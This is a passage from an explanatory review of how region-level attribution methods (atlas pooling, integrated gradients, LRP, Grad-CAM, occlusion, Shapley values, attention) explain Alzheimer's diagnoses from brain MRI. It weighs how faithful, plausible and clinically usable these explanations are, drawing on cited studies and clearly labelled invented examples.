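# Region-level attributions in medical imaging AI: are they faithful, and can clinicians use them?

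## What is a region-level attribution, and what would make it a good explanation?

A region-level attribution gives each named anatomical region in a medical image a score for how much it contributed to a model's prediction. Most work on these attributions concerns magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the brain and the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. The models are usually neural networks, which compute a diagnosis from a scan using millions of learned numbers that doctors can't check directly. Region scores are one way researchers try to explain the diagnosis in terms doctors already use.

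Take an invented patient. A woman of 72 has a brain scan at a memory clinic, and a model gives a probability of 88% that she has Alzheimer's disease. Under the probability comes a table:

| Region | Score |
|---|---|
| Left hippocampus | +0.9 |
| Right hippocampus | +0.6 |
| Ventricles | +0.5 |
| Left middle temporal gyrus | +0.4 |
| Left amygdala | +0.3 |
| Cerebellum | −0.1 |
| All other regions together | −0.2 |

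A neurologist reading this would probably infer that the patient's hippocampi, two small curved structures deep in the temporal lobes that memory depends on, have shrunk. They would also infer that this shrinkage pushed the model towards its answer, that the model would have given a lower probability if the hippocampi were healthy, and that the left hippocampus mattered three times as much as the left amygdala. Because Alzheimer's disease usually shrinks these regions, they would conclude that the prediction is probably right.

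The table alone establishes none of this. The hippocampus could score highly because it has shrunk, because of a blemish in that part of the image, or because the scoring method tends to give the hippocampus high scores whatever the model computes.

### Voxels, atlases and logits

A structural MRI scan records the brain's anatomy, not its activity, as a grid of voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each with a single brightness value. In *Parcel2Progression*, Venkatesh, Madarkar and Mopuri (2026) built a model that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease region by region from grids of 182 × 218 × 182 one-millimetre voxels, or about 7.2 million values per scan.

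An atlas is a reference map of named anatomical regions. Software aligns a patient's scan with the atlas to divide the scan into the same regions. This division is called a parcellation, and each piece is a parcel. The Harvard-Oxford atlas is a common choice, and its cortical part has 48 regions. *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) describes how the atlas's makers brought hand-labelled scans of healthy adults into a common space and computed the probability of each label at every voxel across those people. A voxel near a border can therefore belong partly to one region and partly to its neighbour.

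Other researchers divide the brain differently. Venkatesh and colleagues use 69 Harvard-Oxford parcels and, for comparison, a second atlas with 136. *RegionFM* (Zhang and Tang, 2026) merges the 95 labels in one of its datasets into 15 groups. There is no single correct number of regions, so the same model and scan can yield quite different tables depending on how the brain is divided.

The model is a classifier, which assigns each scan one of a few labels. For a two-way diagnosis, it typically computes a raw score called the logit, *h*, which can be any positive or negative number, and then converts it to a probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*h*)). A logit of 0 gives 50%, a logit of 2 gives 88% and a logit of −2 gives 12%. Zhang and Tang designed a model whose logit is the sum of one term per region plus a constant. If the table above came from such an additive model, its scores would show how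 the prediction was calculated. They add up to 2.4, a constant of −0.4 brings the logit to 2.0, and this converts to 88%. Many attributions don't add up to the logit in this way, and their scores can at most be used to rank regions.

A heatmap, or saliency map, is finer-grained because it scores each pixel, voxel or small patch. Software usually displays it as a coloured layer over the scan.

Two measures of a classifier's performance come up often. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or AUC) is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of patients and the percentage of healthy people whom the model classifies correctly, so a model can't score well just by favoring the larger group. Venkatesh and colleagues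 use data from 493 people with Alzheimer's disease and 1,210 healthy people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large North American cohort. A model that called all of them healthy would be right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%. The Venkatesh model, given one scan per decision, reaches a balanced accuracy of 84% and an AUROC of 0.91. Neither figure measures the quality of an explanation, because a model can separate the groups well using the wrong evidence.

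### What Alzheimer's disease does to the brain

Datasets in this field sort people into three groups: AD (dementia that doctors attribute to Alzheimer's disease), MCI (mild cognitive impairment, a decline that falls short of dementia) and CN (cognitively normal). Researchers often divide MCI into progressive cases, which later became dementia, and stable cases, which did not. Telling these two apart is harder, and Venkatesh and colleagues' balanced accuracy from a single scan falls to 66% on this task.

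A model trained on diagnostic labels learns to predict what the clinic recorded, which is less certain evidence of disease than it looks. Planche, Manjon and colleagues (2022), in *Structural progression of Alzheimer's disease over decades*, note that in the first two phases of ADNI doctors diagnosed "probable" Alzheimer's disease on clinical criteria, with biomarker tests optional. Labels in some datasets do not name the disease at all. In one of the two datasets that Zhang and Tang use, the positive group is everyone who scored above zero on the Clinical Dementia Rating, a scale of impairment from any cause.

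Atrophy, the loss of brain tissue, typically begins in the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, and spreads to the association cortex, the broad areas of the brain's surface that combine information from different sources. The fluid-filled ventricles enlarge as this happens. Planche and colleagues worked out a detailed order by modelling the volumes of 61 grey-matter structures across the lifespan in healthy people and patients. The two groups diverged in 19 structures, starting with the hippocampus and amygdala, followed by the middle temporal gyrus, then the entorhinal, parahippocampal and remaining temporal cortex, then the striatum and thalamus, and finally parts of the frontal, cingulate, parietal and insular cortex. No study has followed people for the decades this takes, so they inferred the sequence from people of different ages, though it agreed well with shorter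 follow-up data.

The losses are substantial once symptoms appear. *Neuroimaging Markers for Determining Former American Football Players at Risk* reports that early-stage patients had 27% less volume in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, and 14.5% less in the superior temporal cortex than controls of the same age.

But even the "known pattern" depends on the measurement. The older Braak stages, which are based on tangles of the protein tau seen in brains after death, put the entorhinal cortex before the hippocampus, the reverse of the MRI order.

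Individual patients depart from the average a good deal. Ferreira, Nordberg and Westman (2020), in *Biological subtypes of Alzheimer disease*, pooled 24 studies and estimated how common each of four subtypes is:

| Subtype | Where the atrophy lies | Pooled frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Hippocampus and association cortex | 55% |
| Limbic-predominant | Mainly the medial temporal lobe | 21% |
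| Hippocampal-sparing | Mainly the association cortex | 17% |
| Minimal atrophy | Little anywhere | 15% |

The figures add up to more than 100% because they are separate estimates, and they depend partly on the cut-offs researchers choose. In *MRI-based atrophy subtypes in a young memory clinic cohort*, Zilioli, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) divide the volume of the hippocampus by that of three cortical regions. They call the quarter of patients with the lowest ratios limbic-predominant and the quarter with the highest ratios cortical-predominant (their term for hippocampal-sparing), so the size of both groups is fixed in advance.

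The subtypes affect how to judge a table of region scores. A table that ranks the parietal cortex first and the hippocampus near the bottom may be right for a hippocampal-sparing patient. A patient with minimal atrophy may have no visible shrinkage for any score to reflect. According to the 2026 review *Alzheimer's disease*, structural scans may also look normal at the very start of the disease, even though its markers are already abnormal.

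### Why regions, and where the scores come from

Radiologists already describe Alzheimer's disease by named structure. At the Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, where Zilioli and colleagues worked, neuroradiologists routinely rate medial temporal atrophy and global cortical atrophy on standard visual scales. These ratings are enough to assign a subtype. *Subtypes of Alzheimer's Disease Display Distinct Network Abnormalities* classifies an abnormal medial temporal rating with normal posterior and frontal ratings as limbic-predominant disease, and the opposite combination as hippocampal-sparing disease. Two raters who scored the same scans separately agreed well, with a weighted kappa between 0.70 and 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance).

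A heatmap fits this practice poorly. Zhang and Tang point out that it can show where the evidence lies without quantifying any structure's contribution, so the reader has to judge by eye how much of the colour falls on the hippocampus. A region score is a single number that a neurologist can compare with a visual rating, a measured volume or the same score in another patient. However, a high score for the hippocampus doesn't show why the score is high. The reason could be size, brightness or a badly aligned atlas.

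Researchers can get such scores in two ways, which Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024) call post-hoc and intrinsic in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*. In the post-hoc approach, researchers train an ordinary model, compute a heatmap for it and add up its values within each parcel of an atlas. In the intrinsic approach, they design the model to work region by region, often with region tokens (vectors that each represent one region), and read the scores off the model's own computation. Venkatesh and colleagues take the intrinsic approach. Their model gives every parcel a weight, the weights add up to one, and the weighted mixture of parcels determines the diagnosis.

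### Three standards that can come apart

People who call an explanation "good" may mean any of three things.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution reflects what influenced the model's output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) uses a demanding version of this definition, in which the explanation should identify all the image regions that substantially influence the output, and no others.

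Plausibility is the degree to which an attribution looks right to an expert or matches medical knowledge.

Clinical usability is whether the explanation improves clinicians' decisions, including their ability to reject a wrong prediction.

Terms for these criteria vary. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration, uses "fidelity" for faithfulness and "usefulness" for something close to usability. It adds a fourth criterion, consistency, meaning that the explanation stays much the same when the image changes slightly.

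Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness require different tests. An engineer can test faithfulness without a doctor, by altering parts of the scan and measuring how the model's logit changes. Testing plausibility requires an expert or an expert's annotations, but strictly speaking no access to the model's workings. Lago and colleagues hold that usefulness can only be tested in studies with medical professionals, for instance by having them perform the same task with and without the explanation.

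An example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose a hospital prepared its patients' scans with one version of skull-removing software and its healthy volunteers' scans with another, and the two versions trim the edge of the brain slightly differently. A model trained on these scans learns to use only the outline of the brain. It performs very well on further scans from the same hospital.

Suppose we have two heatmaps for this model. The first highlights the hippocampus. A neurologist finds it convincing, but swapping in a healthy hippocampus doesn't change the logit, so the map is plausible but unfaithful. The second highlights a thin rim around the brain. It makes no sense as a picture of Alzheimer's disease, but re-trimming the edge changes the logit from 2.0 to −1.5, so the map is faithful but implausible.

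Usability is a separate question. Suppose the model classifies a healthy man as ill. The hippocampus map gives the neurologist a reason to accept the error. The rim might lead her to reject it if she takes the rim as a warning rather than dismissing it as noise, but we can't tell which she would do by inspecting the map.

Region scores add another complication because an atlas has no region for the brain's outline. The voxels along the edge belong to frontal, parietal and temporal parcels. Even if the attributions along the edge are faithful, summing them within those parcels would produce a table with high scores across the cortex, which a neurologist could easily mistake for the later stages of Alzheimer's disease.

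Real models behave like this one. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from the British healthcare AI research hub CHAI, shows a brain tumour classifier that labelled a scan correctly by relying on the eyeball. The explanation that exposed this was useful because it was implausible. Researchers worry more about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns "may be the worst-case scenario". That paper is about language models, but its warning applies with some force in a clinic. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) points out that heatmaps can raise users' confidence even when they do not reflect how the model decided.

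A heatmap can become more plausible without becoming more faithful, but the two are easy to confuse because, as Munroe and colleagues note, there is usually no true answer to check an explanation against. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) measured plausibility and faithfulness separately in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They trained a brain tumour classifier on MRI slices from 233 patients, once normally and once with an added training term that encourages heatmaps to stay consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. With the added term, the brightest point of the heatmap fell inside the tumour in 36% of images, up from 27%. A reader who saw only the heatmaps would have concluded that the explanations had improved, but three tests of faithfulness showed no matching improvement. One favoured the new model, one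 favoured the old, and the third came out at 0.57 for both. The study used only one dataset and one type of network, and the differences on the faithfulness tests were small.

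## How are heatmaps turned into region scores, and how much do the choices matter?

In the post-hoc approach, researchers must choose a method for scoring voxels and a rule for pooling the scores within each parcel. Both can change which region scores highest, as can the choice of atlas.

### Scoring voxels

The simplest voxel score is a gradient. If *S* is the model's score for Alzheimer's disease (usually the logit) and *x*ᵢ is the brightness of voxel *i*, the gradient ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ is the rate at which *S* would change if that voxel became slightly brighter. Gradients are quick to compute, but they only describe the effect of small changes. Munroe and colleagues describe a problem called saturation, in which *S* can level off where the evidence is already strong, so the voxels that decided the diagnosis may have gradients close to zero.

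Integrated gradients is a method that deals with saturation by comparing the scan *x* with a baseline image *x*′, often a blank one. Software moves from the baseline to the scan in *m* small steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the difference in brightness:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × average over *k* = 1 … *m* of ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ, computed at *x*′ + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x*′)

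Suppose *S* depends on one voxel, and equals that voxel's brightness up to 1, then stays at 1. If the patient's voxel has a brightness of 2, its gradient is 0, which suggests that the voxel doesn't matter. But on the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in brightness, 2, gives a score of 1, which is how much the voxel added to *S*. In general, the voxel scores add up to *S*(*x*) − *S*(*x*′), apart from a small error that shrinks as the steps get smaller.

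The baseline matters a lot, though. A voxel as dark as the baseline scores zero, however heavily the model relies on its darkness. This is a problem in Alzheimer's disease because the fluid in the ventricles looks dark on the usual structural scan. With a black baseline, an enlarged ventricle will get very little credit even if the model depends on it.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network. At each layer, every neuron shares out its relevance among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what each one contributed. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, use this rule for the share that neuron *i* gets from neuron *j*:

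*R*ᵢⱼ = [(1 + β) × *z*⁺ᵢⱼ / *z*⁺ⱼ − β × *z*⁻ᵢⱼ / *z*⁻ⱼ] × *R*ⱼ

Here *R*ⱼ is the relevance of neuron *j*, *z*⁺ᵢⱼ is the positive input it got from neuron *i*, and *z*⁺ⱼ is its total positive input. The *z*⁻ terms are the same quantities for negative input. The researcher sets β. If a neuron has a relevance of 1 and its three inputs contributed +3, +1 and −2, the inputs get relevances of 0.75, 0.25 and 0 with β = 0, and 1.5, 0.5 and −1 with β = 1. Both sets add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same on the way back to the voxels, but with β = 0 the heatmap leaves out all the evidence against the disease.

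Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) doesn't go all the way back to the voxels. It applies to convolutional neural networks, which scan an image with small filters and record where each filter responds in a grid called an activation map. For each map *A*ᵏ in a late layer, software averages the gradient of *S* over the whole map to get a weight *w*ₖ. Then it adds up the weighted maps:

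Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ᵏ)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Finally, software enlarges the result to the size of the scan.

Enlarging the map hides how coarse it is. In the network that Böhle and colleagues trained, the grid at the last convolutional layer is 12 times coarser in each direction than the input scan. One cell of a Grad-CAM map from that layer would cover about 12 × 12 × 12 mm, or 1,728 voxels, so a hippocampus of 4,000 voxels would have the volume of little more than two cells. The cells covering it would also include parts of the amygdala and the ventricle. A table with separate scores for these structures would therefore imply more precision than the map has. Earlier layers give finer maps, but Munroe and colleagues note that these layers respond mostly to edges, so their heatmaps mostly highlight edges too.

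### Scoring whole regions directly

Occlusion is easier to understand than any of these methods. Software blanks out part of the scan, runs the model again and records how far the score falls. The part can be a small cube that moves across the brain, or it can be an atlas region *r*:

Occlusion score of *r* = *S*(scan) − *S*(scan with *r* blanked out)

If blanking out the left hippocampus lowers the logit from 2.0 to 1.2, the left hippocampus scores 0.8. Munroe and colleagues point out that the logit may fall because the altered scan looks unlike anything in the training data, and that the result also depends on the size of the blanked-out part and the value that fills it.

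Occlusion also gives misleading scores when two regions carry the same evidence. Suppose a model gives a logit of 2 if either hippocampus looks shrunken and 0 if neither does, and a patient has two shrunken hippocampi. Replacing only the left one with a healthy one leaves the logit at 2, so the left one scores 0. The right one scores 0 for the same reason, even though together they account for the entire logit.

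Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by averaging a region's effect over every order in which the regions could be added to the scan. In the example, the left hippocampus adds 2 if it comes before the right one and 0 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 1. The right one also gets 1, and the two values add up to the logit. For *n* regions the formula is:

φᵣ = Σ over *T* of [|*T*|! (*n* − |*T*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*T* and *r*) − *v*(*T*)]

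*T* runs through every set of regions that leaves out *r*, |*T*| is the number of regions in the set, and *v*(*T*) is the model's score when only those regions are present. The 48 cortical regions of the Harvard-Oxford atlas give about 281 trillion combinations of present and absent regions, so in practice researchers estimate the values from a random sample of these. They also have to decide what an "absent" region should look like, as they do with occlusion.

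Permutation importance needs a table of measurements, such as the thickness of each cortical region in each person. Software shuffles one region's values among the people in the test set, so that each person gets somebody else's, and measures how much worse the model performs:

Importance of *r* = performance on the real data − performance after shuffling *r*

Shuffling a region's values shows how the model uses that region across a whole group, so it can't explain why one patient got a particular diagnosis. Like occlusion, it underestimates a region's importance when another region carries the same information. For example, the model can still use the right hippocampus when the left one's values are shuffled.

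### Sum, mean or gain

For methods that score voxels, the second step is to combine the scores within each region. Böhle and colleagues compare three ways of doing this:

- The **sum** adds up the scores of all the voxels in the region.
- The **mean**, which they call density, divides the sum by the number of voxels.
- The **gain** divides the patient's sum by the average sum for the same region in healthy controls.

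These can give three different answers. Here are invented figures for one patient:

| Region | Voxels | Mean | Sum | Average sum in controls | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cortical region | 20,000 | 0.001 | 20 | 16 | 1.25 |
| Hippocampus | 4,000 | 0.003 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Small deep region | 500 | 0.0008 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 10 |

In the same heatmap, the cortical region ranks first by sum, the hippocampus by mean, and the small deep region by gain.

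The right rule depends on what the reader wants to know. The sum is the only one of the three that measures a region's share of the prediction. If the voxel scores add up to the logit, as they do in some forms of LRP, then so do the regional sums, provided the regions cover the whole image without overlapping. But tiny scores, including noise, add up in large regions. The mean shows where relevance is concentrated, which is closer to what a radiologist means by a "hot spot", but it is a poor guide to how much the region contributed overall. The gain shows how the patient differs from healthy people. It can be very high for a region that contributed almost nothing, like the small deep region in the table, because dividing by a control average close to zero produces a very large ratio.

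The sum also depends on how finely the atlas divides the brain. If another atlas splits the large cortical region into two equal halves, each half gets a sum of about 10 and the hippocampus moves into first place with 12, even though the patient and the model are the same.

Region scores also depend on how researchers handle negative voxel scores. They may add up all the scores as they are, add up their absolute values, or add up only the positive ones. A region with +5 in one part and −5 in another would score 0, 10 or 5, respectively. "Summed relevance" can mean any of these, so readers need to check which one a paper uses.

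### The first detailed atlas analysis

Böhle and colleagues were among the first to analyse heatmaps for Alzheimer's disease region by region. Earlier researchers had mostly noted by eye that the hippocampus, the amygdala or the ventricles were highlighted. Böhle and colleagues used 969 scans of 193 patients and 151 healthy controls from ADNI. They warped every scan to fit a standard brain, trained a convolutional network to tell the two groups apart, and tested it on 30 patients and 30 controls held out of training. The network classified 88% of the test scans correctly.

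They then computed two heatmaps per scan, one with LRP (β = 0) and one with guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network. They pooled both over the regions of the Neuromorphometrics atlas.

Region size largely determined the ranking by sum for both methods. Even so, LRP gave patients consistently higher sums than controls. Guided backpropagation did not, and it gave controls higher values in some regions, including the cerebral white matter and the cerebellum. This is consistent with what a gradient measures, which is where a small change would move the prediction. The prediction can be just as sensitive to such changes in a healthy brain. The top LRP regions by gain were all in the temporal lobe: the transverse temporal gyrus, the hippocampus, the planum temporale and the amygdala.

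Among patients whom the network classified correctly, those with a smaller hippocampus tended to have more LRP relevance there (a correlation of −0.56). For guided backpropagation, the correlation was 0.10, indistinguishable from zero. Böhle and colleagues also compared the two patients with the most dissimilar regional scores among those to whom the network gave more than 90% for Alzheimer's disease. In one, relevance was concentrated in the hippocampus and neighbouring regions, while in the other it lay mainly in the frontal lobe and the superior temporal gyrus. They suggest that such "fingerprints" might correspond to subtypes of the disease, but they didn't test this, and the differences could also be quirks of the network.

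The LRP result is encouraging but limited. The correlation with volume shrank to −0.36 when β was set to 1, so the result depends partly on a setting that has nothing to do with the patient. The paper also warns that the correlation isn't evidence of cause. All these results come from a single trained network.

### What researchers do now

The same two-step method is still in use. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025), which investigates whether Alzheimer's classifiers pick up on characteristics such as sex and race, takes the positive Grad-CAM values for each scan and uses them to rank the regions of an atlas.

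Zhu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, applied integrated gradients to positron emission tomography (PET) scans, which show how much glucose each part of the brain uses. Their model separated people with MCI from healthy people with an AUC of 0.88 on 278 examinations from one hospital. They kept the positive attributions to the MCI logit and pooled them by region using AAL3, another anatomical atlas. Regions at the back of the brain scored highest, led by the left calcarine cortex, which handles vision, and the inferior occipital cortex.

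This list is surprising because glucose use in the visual cortex usually holds up well in Alzheimer's disease. The model may have found a real difference between the two groups. But the visual cortex also tends to be bright on these scans, and integrated gradients multiplies by brightness if the baseline is blank. Patient selection may also explain the result, because Zhu and colleagues required clear age-related brain changes in the MCI group but describe no such requirement for the healthy group. They also rescaled the scores so that the top region gets 1, so a reader can't tell what share of the logit it accounts for. They caution in the figure caption that the scores don't represent "causal anatomy or imaging biomarkers".

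In *NeuroAlign*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that their results are candidate patterns that the model emphasises, not validated clinical or causal biomarkers. Their model detects cognitive impairment from four kinds of input: two describe how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together, one describes local activity and one describes the condition of the white matter. Their method for explaining a prediction doesn't use gradients. It turns each of the model's internal activation maps for one input into a mask with values between 0 and 1, multiplies the input by each mask, runs the model on the result and records the probability of the diagnosis. The final heatmap is a weighted sum of the masks, with more weight on those that kept the probability high.

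Two of their four inputs also raise a pooling problem that structural scans don't. These inputs record connections between 164 regions, so the heatmap gives a score to each of the 13,366 pairs of regions. Anyone who wants a score for the hippocampus alone has to decide how to split each connection's score between the two regions it joins.

### Changing the atlas

Alotaibi, Alhothali and Ali (2025), in *3DVIT-GAT*, provide a rare side-by-side comparison of two atlases, though for depression and not for Alzheimer's disease. They trained one version of their model on the 116 regions of the AAL atlas, which follows anatomy, and another on the 160 regions of the Dosenbach atlas, which follows brain function. The two were about equally accurate, at 79.7% and 80.9%. The researchers then used the same explanation method to find the ten regions that mattered most for recognising depressed patients:

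| Rank | Dosenbach atlas | AAL atlas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Left precentral gyrus |
| 2 | Right inferior parietal lobule | Right insula |
| 3 | Left inferior cerebellum | Left middle temporal pole |
| 4 | Left posterior occipital cortex | Right superior parietal gyrus |
| 5 | Left precentral gyrus | Left gyrus rectus |
| 6 | Left basal ganglia | Left middle frontal gyrus |
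| 7 | Left ventral frontal cortex | Right middle occipital gyrus |
| 8 | Left precentral gyrus (second area) | Right olfactory cortex |
| 9 | Left inferior cerebellum (second area) | Left superior temporal pole |
| 10 | Right parietal cortex | Left Heschl's gyrus |

Changing the atlas altered the list of regions far more than changing the diagnosis did. Only the left precentral gyrus is clearly in both the AAL and Dosenbach lists, although the right parietal entries may overlap. The AAL list has three temporal regions and none in the cerebellum, while the Dosenbach list has two cerebellar areas and no temporal regions. When Alotaibi and colleagues kept the Dosenbach atlas and looked at what mattered for recognising healthy people, nine of the ten entries were the same as for depressed patients.

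The atlas may not explain all of this difference, because each atlas had its own trained model, and two models can differ for other reasons. A cleaner test would pool the voxel scores from a single model's heatmap over both atlases. Still, a doctor who read only one list could not tell from it that an equally accurate model could give the other. Munroe and colleagues report a related result for autism, where the fineness of the atlas changed which features came out as important. They also cite evidence that removing the skull from the images, a routine preparation step, often alters the explanation.

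### Retraining the model

Training a neural network involves chance. The network starts from random numbers and sees the scans in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce two different networks. Eitel and Ritter (2019), in *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, measured how much this affects region scores. They trained the same network ten times on the ADNI scans that Böhle and colleagues had used. Balanced accuracy ranged from 83% to 90%. They computed heatmaps for every run with four methods, pooled them over the atlas and counted how many of the top ten regions each pair of runs had in common, ignoring the order within the ten. On average the overlap was:

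| Method | Sum | Mean | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 96.8% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Guided backpropagation | 96.6% | 80.6% | 68.6% |
| Occlusion | 84.6% | 74.2% | 67.8% |
| Gradient × input | 72.6% | 69.0% | 46.4% |

Gradient × input multiplies each voxel's gradient by its brightness. The averages seem to include each run's perfect match with itself, because all twelve figures are multiples of 0.2. That fits 100 comparisons, with every run compared against all ten runs including itself, but not the 45 distinct pairs. If so, real agreement is a little lower, and the worst figure would be about 40% instead of 46%.

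The sum is stable largely because it favours big regions, and regions are the same size in every run. Eitel and Ritter found that the cerebral white matter and the cerebellum received most of the attribution. A list of the ten largest regions in the atlas would score 100% on this test without any model, so the top scores of the sum and LRP don't show that they are the best pooling rule and the best method.

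The heatmaps themselves support this suspicion. When regions were ranked by summed relevance, guided backpropagation produced almost the same top ten in every run, yet Eitel and Ritter report clear differences between the average heatmaps from its ten runs. Some highlighted the hippocampus, the region a neurologist cares about most, and at least three did not. Some gave a lot of relevance to the cerebellum, and nearly all gave some to the edge of the brain.

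Eitel and Ritter consider methods that give similar results across runs "highly preferable". This is reasonable if the ten networks all use the same evidence. If they don't, a faithful method should give different results, and a method that gives similar ones is missing differences between the networks. Guided backpropagation may be such a method. Munroe and colleagues cite an analysis which found that its maps don't depend on the parameters in the network's higher layers, so the maps will look stable when those parameters change. Eitel and Ritter's test can't show whether a method is stable because the networks use the same evidence or because it misses their differences, since nobody knows which regions each of the ten networks used.

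It does show that one list of regions from one trained network is weak evidence, particularly when the regions are scored by gain. Unfortunately, this is what most papers offer. Of the 75 brain imaging studies that Munroe and colleagues reviewed, 62 included no test of whether their explanations were robust. Some of the tests that researchers did run are less reassuring than they sound. In one study, researchers trained the same kind of network on ADNI and on their own hospital's scans, and concluded that the explanations were stable because the two average maps had a correlation of 0.59. That means one map accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. Researchers have found similar repeatability problems with heatmaps for chest X-rays.

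Munroe and colleagues recommend averaging explanations over several training runs. This makes sense for research into the disease, where the goal is to find regions that many models rely on, which some researchers then compare with meta-analyses of atrophy. It makes less sense in a clinic that uses a single model, because the average may not describe that model. The clinic could also average the logits of all ten models. With integrated gradients, the averaged scores would then exactly equal the scores for the combined prediction, provided every model used the same baseline.

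*Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues, 2026) compares feature rankings across model types and data sources. The researchers trained seven types of model on ADNI to separate patients from healthy people, using regional cortical thickness along with other data such as age, genes and test results. They then computed permutation importance for each model in ADNI and in two other cohorts, one American and one Australian, giving 21 rankings. Only four features were in the top 30 of all 21: the thickness of one area in the left temporal pole, the thickness of one in the right, age, and APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease.

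Only two brain measurements were in the top 30, which is strikingly few for such a generous standard. The models' accuracy explains part of this. Their AUCs were above 0.9 in ADNI and the Australian cohort but only around 0.7 in the other American one, and shuffling a feature can't lower performance much when a model already performs poorly. Correlation between measurements probably explains more. Neighbouring parts of the temporal lobe thin together, so one model may rely on one part and the next model on another, and permutation importance is low for both. If so, the models rely on the temporal lobe more consistently than the count suggests, and using broader regions would give more stable rankings.

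### When the atlas doesn't fit the brain

Every pooled score depends on the atlas labels matching the patient's anatomy, so that voxels labelled "hippocampus", for example, contain the patient's hippocampus. When Böhle and colleagues name a region, they mean a location in the atlas, not the anatomy of a particular patient. They expect the match to be imperfect, and worse in Alzheimer's disease because of atrophy. The scores are therefore least reliable in patients with Alzheimer's, for whom they matter most.

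A rough calculation shows how much a small misalignment of the atlas can change a region's score. If the hippocampus is treated as a box of 40 × 10 × 10 mm, an atlas label shifted 2 mm across its width misses a fifth of the hippocampus and includes the same volume of a neighbouring structure, which may be the ventricle. If relevance were spread evenly, the hippocampus would lose a fifth of its score. But a network that detects shrinkage is likely to respond to the border between tissue and fluid. If half the relevance lies within 2 mm of that border, the hippocampus loses half its score. A total of 12 would become 6, and the gain in the table of invented scores above would fall from 3 to 1.5.

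A small misalignment between the scan and the atlas may not change the model's prediction. Böhle and colleagues randomly shifted the training scans by up to 2 voxels so that the network would learn to ignore small differences in position. The atlas labels do not adjust for these differences, so a correct and confident diagnosis does not show that the relevance was assigned to the right region.

Warping scans to fit a standard brain also removes some of the size differences a network could detect. A perfect warp would stretch a shrunken hippocampus back to normal size. In practice the match is only partial, so the warped scan contains some of the original shrinkage, along with any distortions the stretching introduced. High relevance in the hippocampus could come from either.

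Researchers can avoid this by keeping each scan in its original shape and using segmentation software to outline that patient's regions, but errors in the outlines then replace errors in the warp. Suppose a patient's hippocampus has shrunk to 3,000 voxels with a total relevance of 12, and the software draws it at 4,000 by including some fluid with no relevance. The sum is still 12, but the mean falls from 0.004 to 0.003. If the software instead draws the hippocampus too small and leaves out relevant voxels at its border, the sum falls. An engineer could measure how much these errors matter without retraining the model, by shifting or redrawing the labels slightly on the same heatmap and checking whether the top regions stay the same.

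## How do models built from region tokens attribute a diagnosis?

In the intrinsic approach, researchers build the atlas into the model, and the region scores come directly from the model's calculation. This solves some of the problems with pooled heatmaps, but a region's score usually isn't the amount that the region added to the prediction.

### Patches, tokens and self-attention

Most of these models are transformers, neural networks that work on a set of vectors called tokens. A vision transformer cuts an image into equal patches and turns the brightness values in each patch into a token. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) tested a standard vision transformer on four kinds of medical image. The model cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into patches of 16 × 16, which makes 196 tokens, and adds a class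 token that doesn't belong to any patch. The class token gathers information from the others, and the model computes the diagnosis from it.

Tokens exchange information through self-attention. The model computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, it measures how well *i*'s query matches every token's key, converts the results into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values:

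*a*ᵢⱼ = softmax over *j* of (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

New information for token *i* = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ

Here *d* is the number of entries in each key vector. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. For example, it turns 2, 1 and 0 into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model then adds the new information to the token's old vector (the residual connection) and passes the sum through a small network. This completes one of the 12 layers in a typical vision transformer.

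### Token mixing and attention rollout

After one layer, the token for a patch in the hippocampus also contains information from other patches. After 12 layers, it may contain information from the whole brain. A heatmap can still highlight that patch and label it "hippocampus", but the information that influenced the diagnosis may have come from the ventricles.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how misleading this token mixing can make attention weights. They trained a six-layer language model to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They then blanked out each word in turn, recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed, and compared these changes with the attention that the class token gave each word. The two agreed fairly well in the first layer, with a rank correlation of 0.69, but the correlation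 was between −0.11 and 0.20 in the next four layers and 0.29 in the last.

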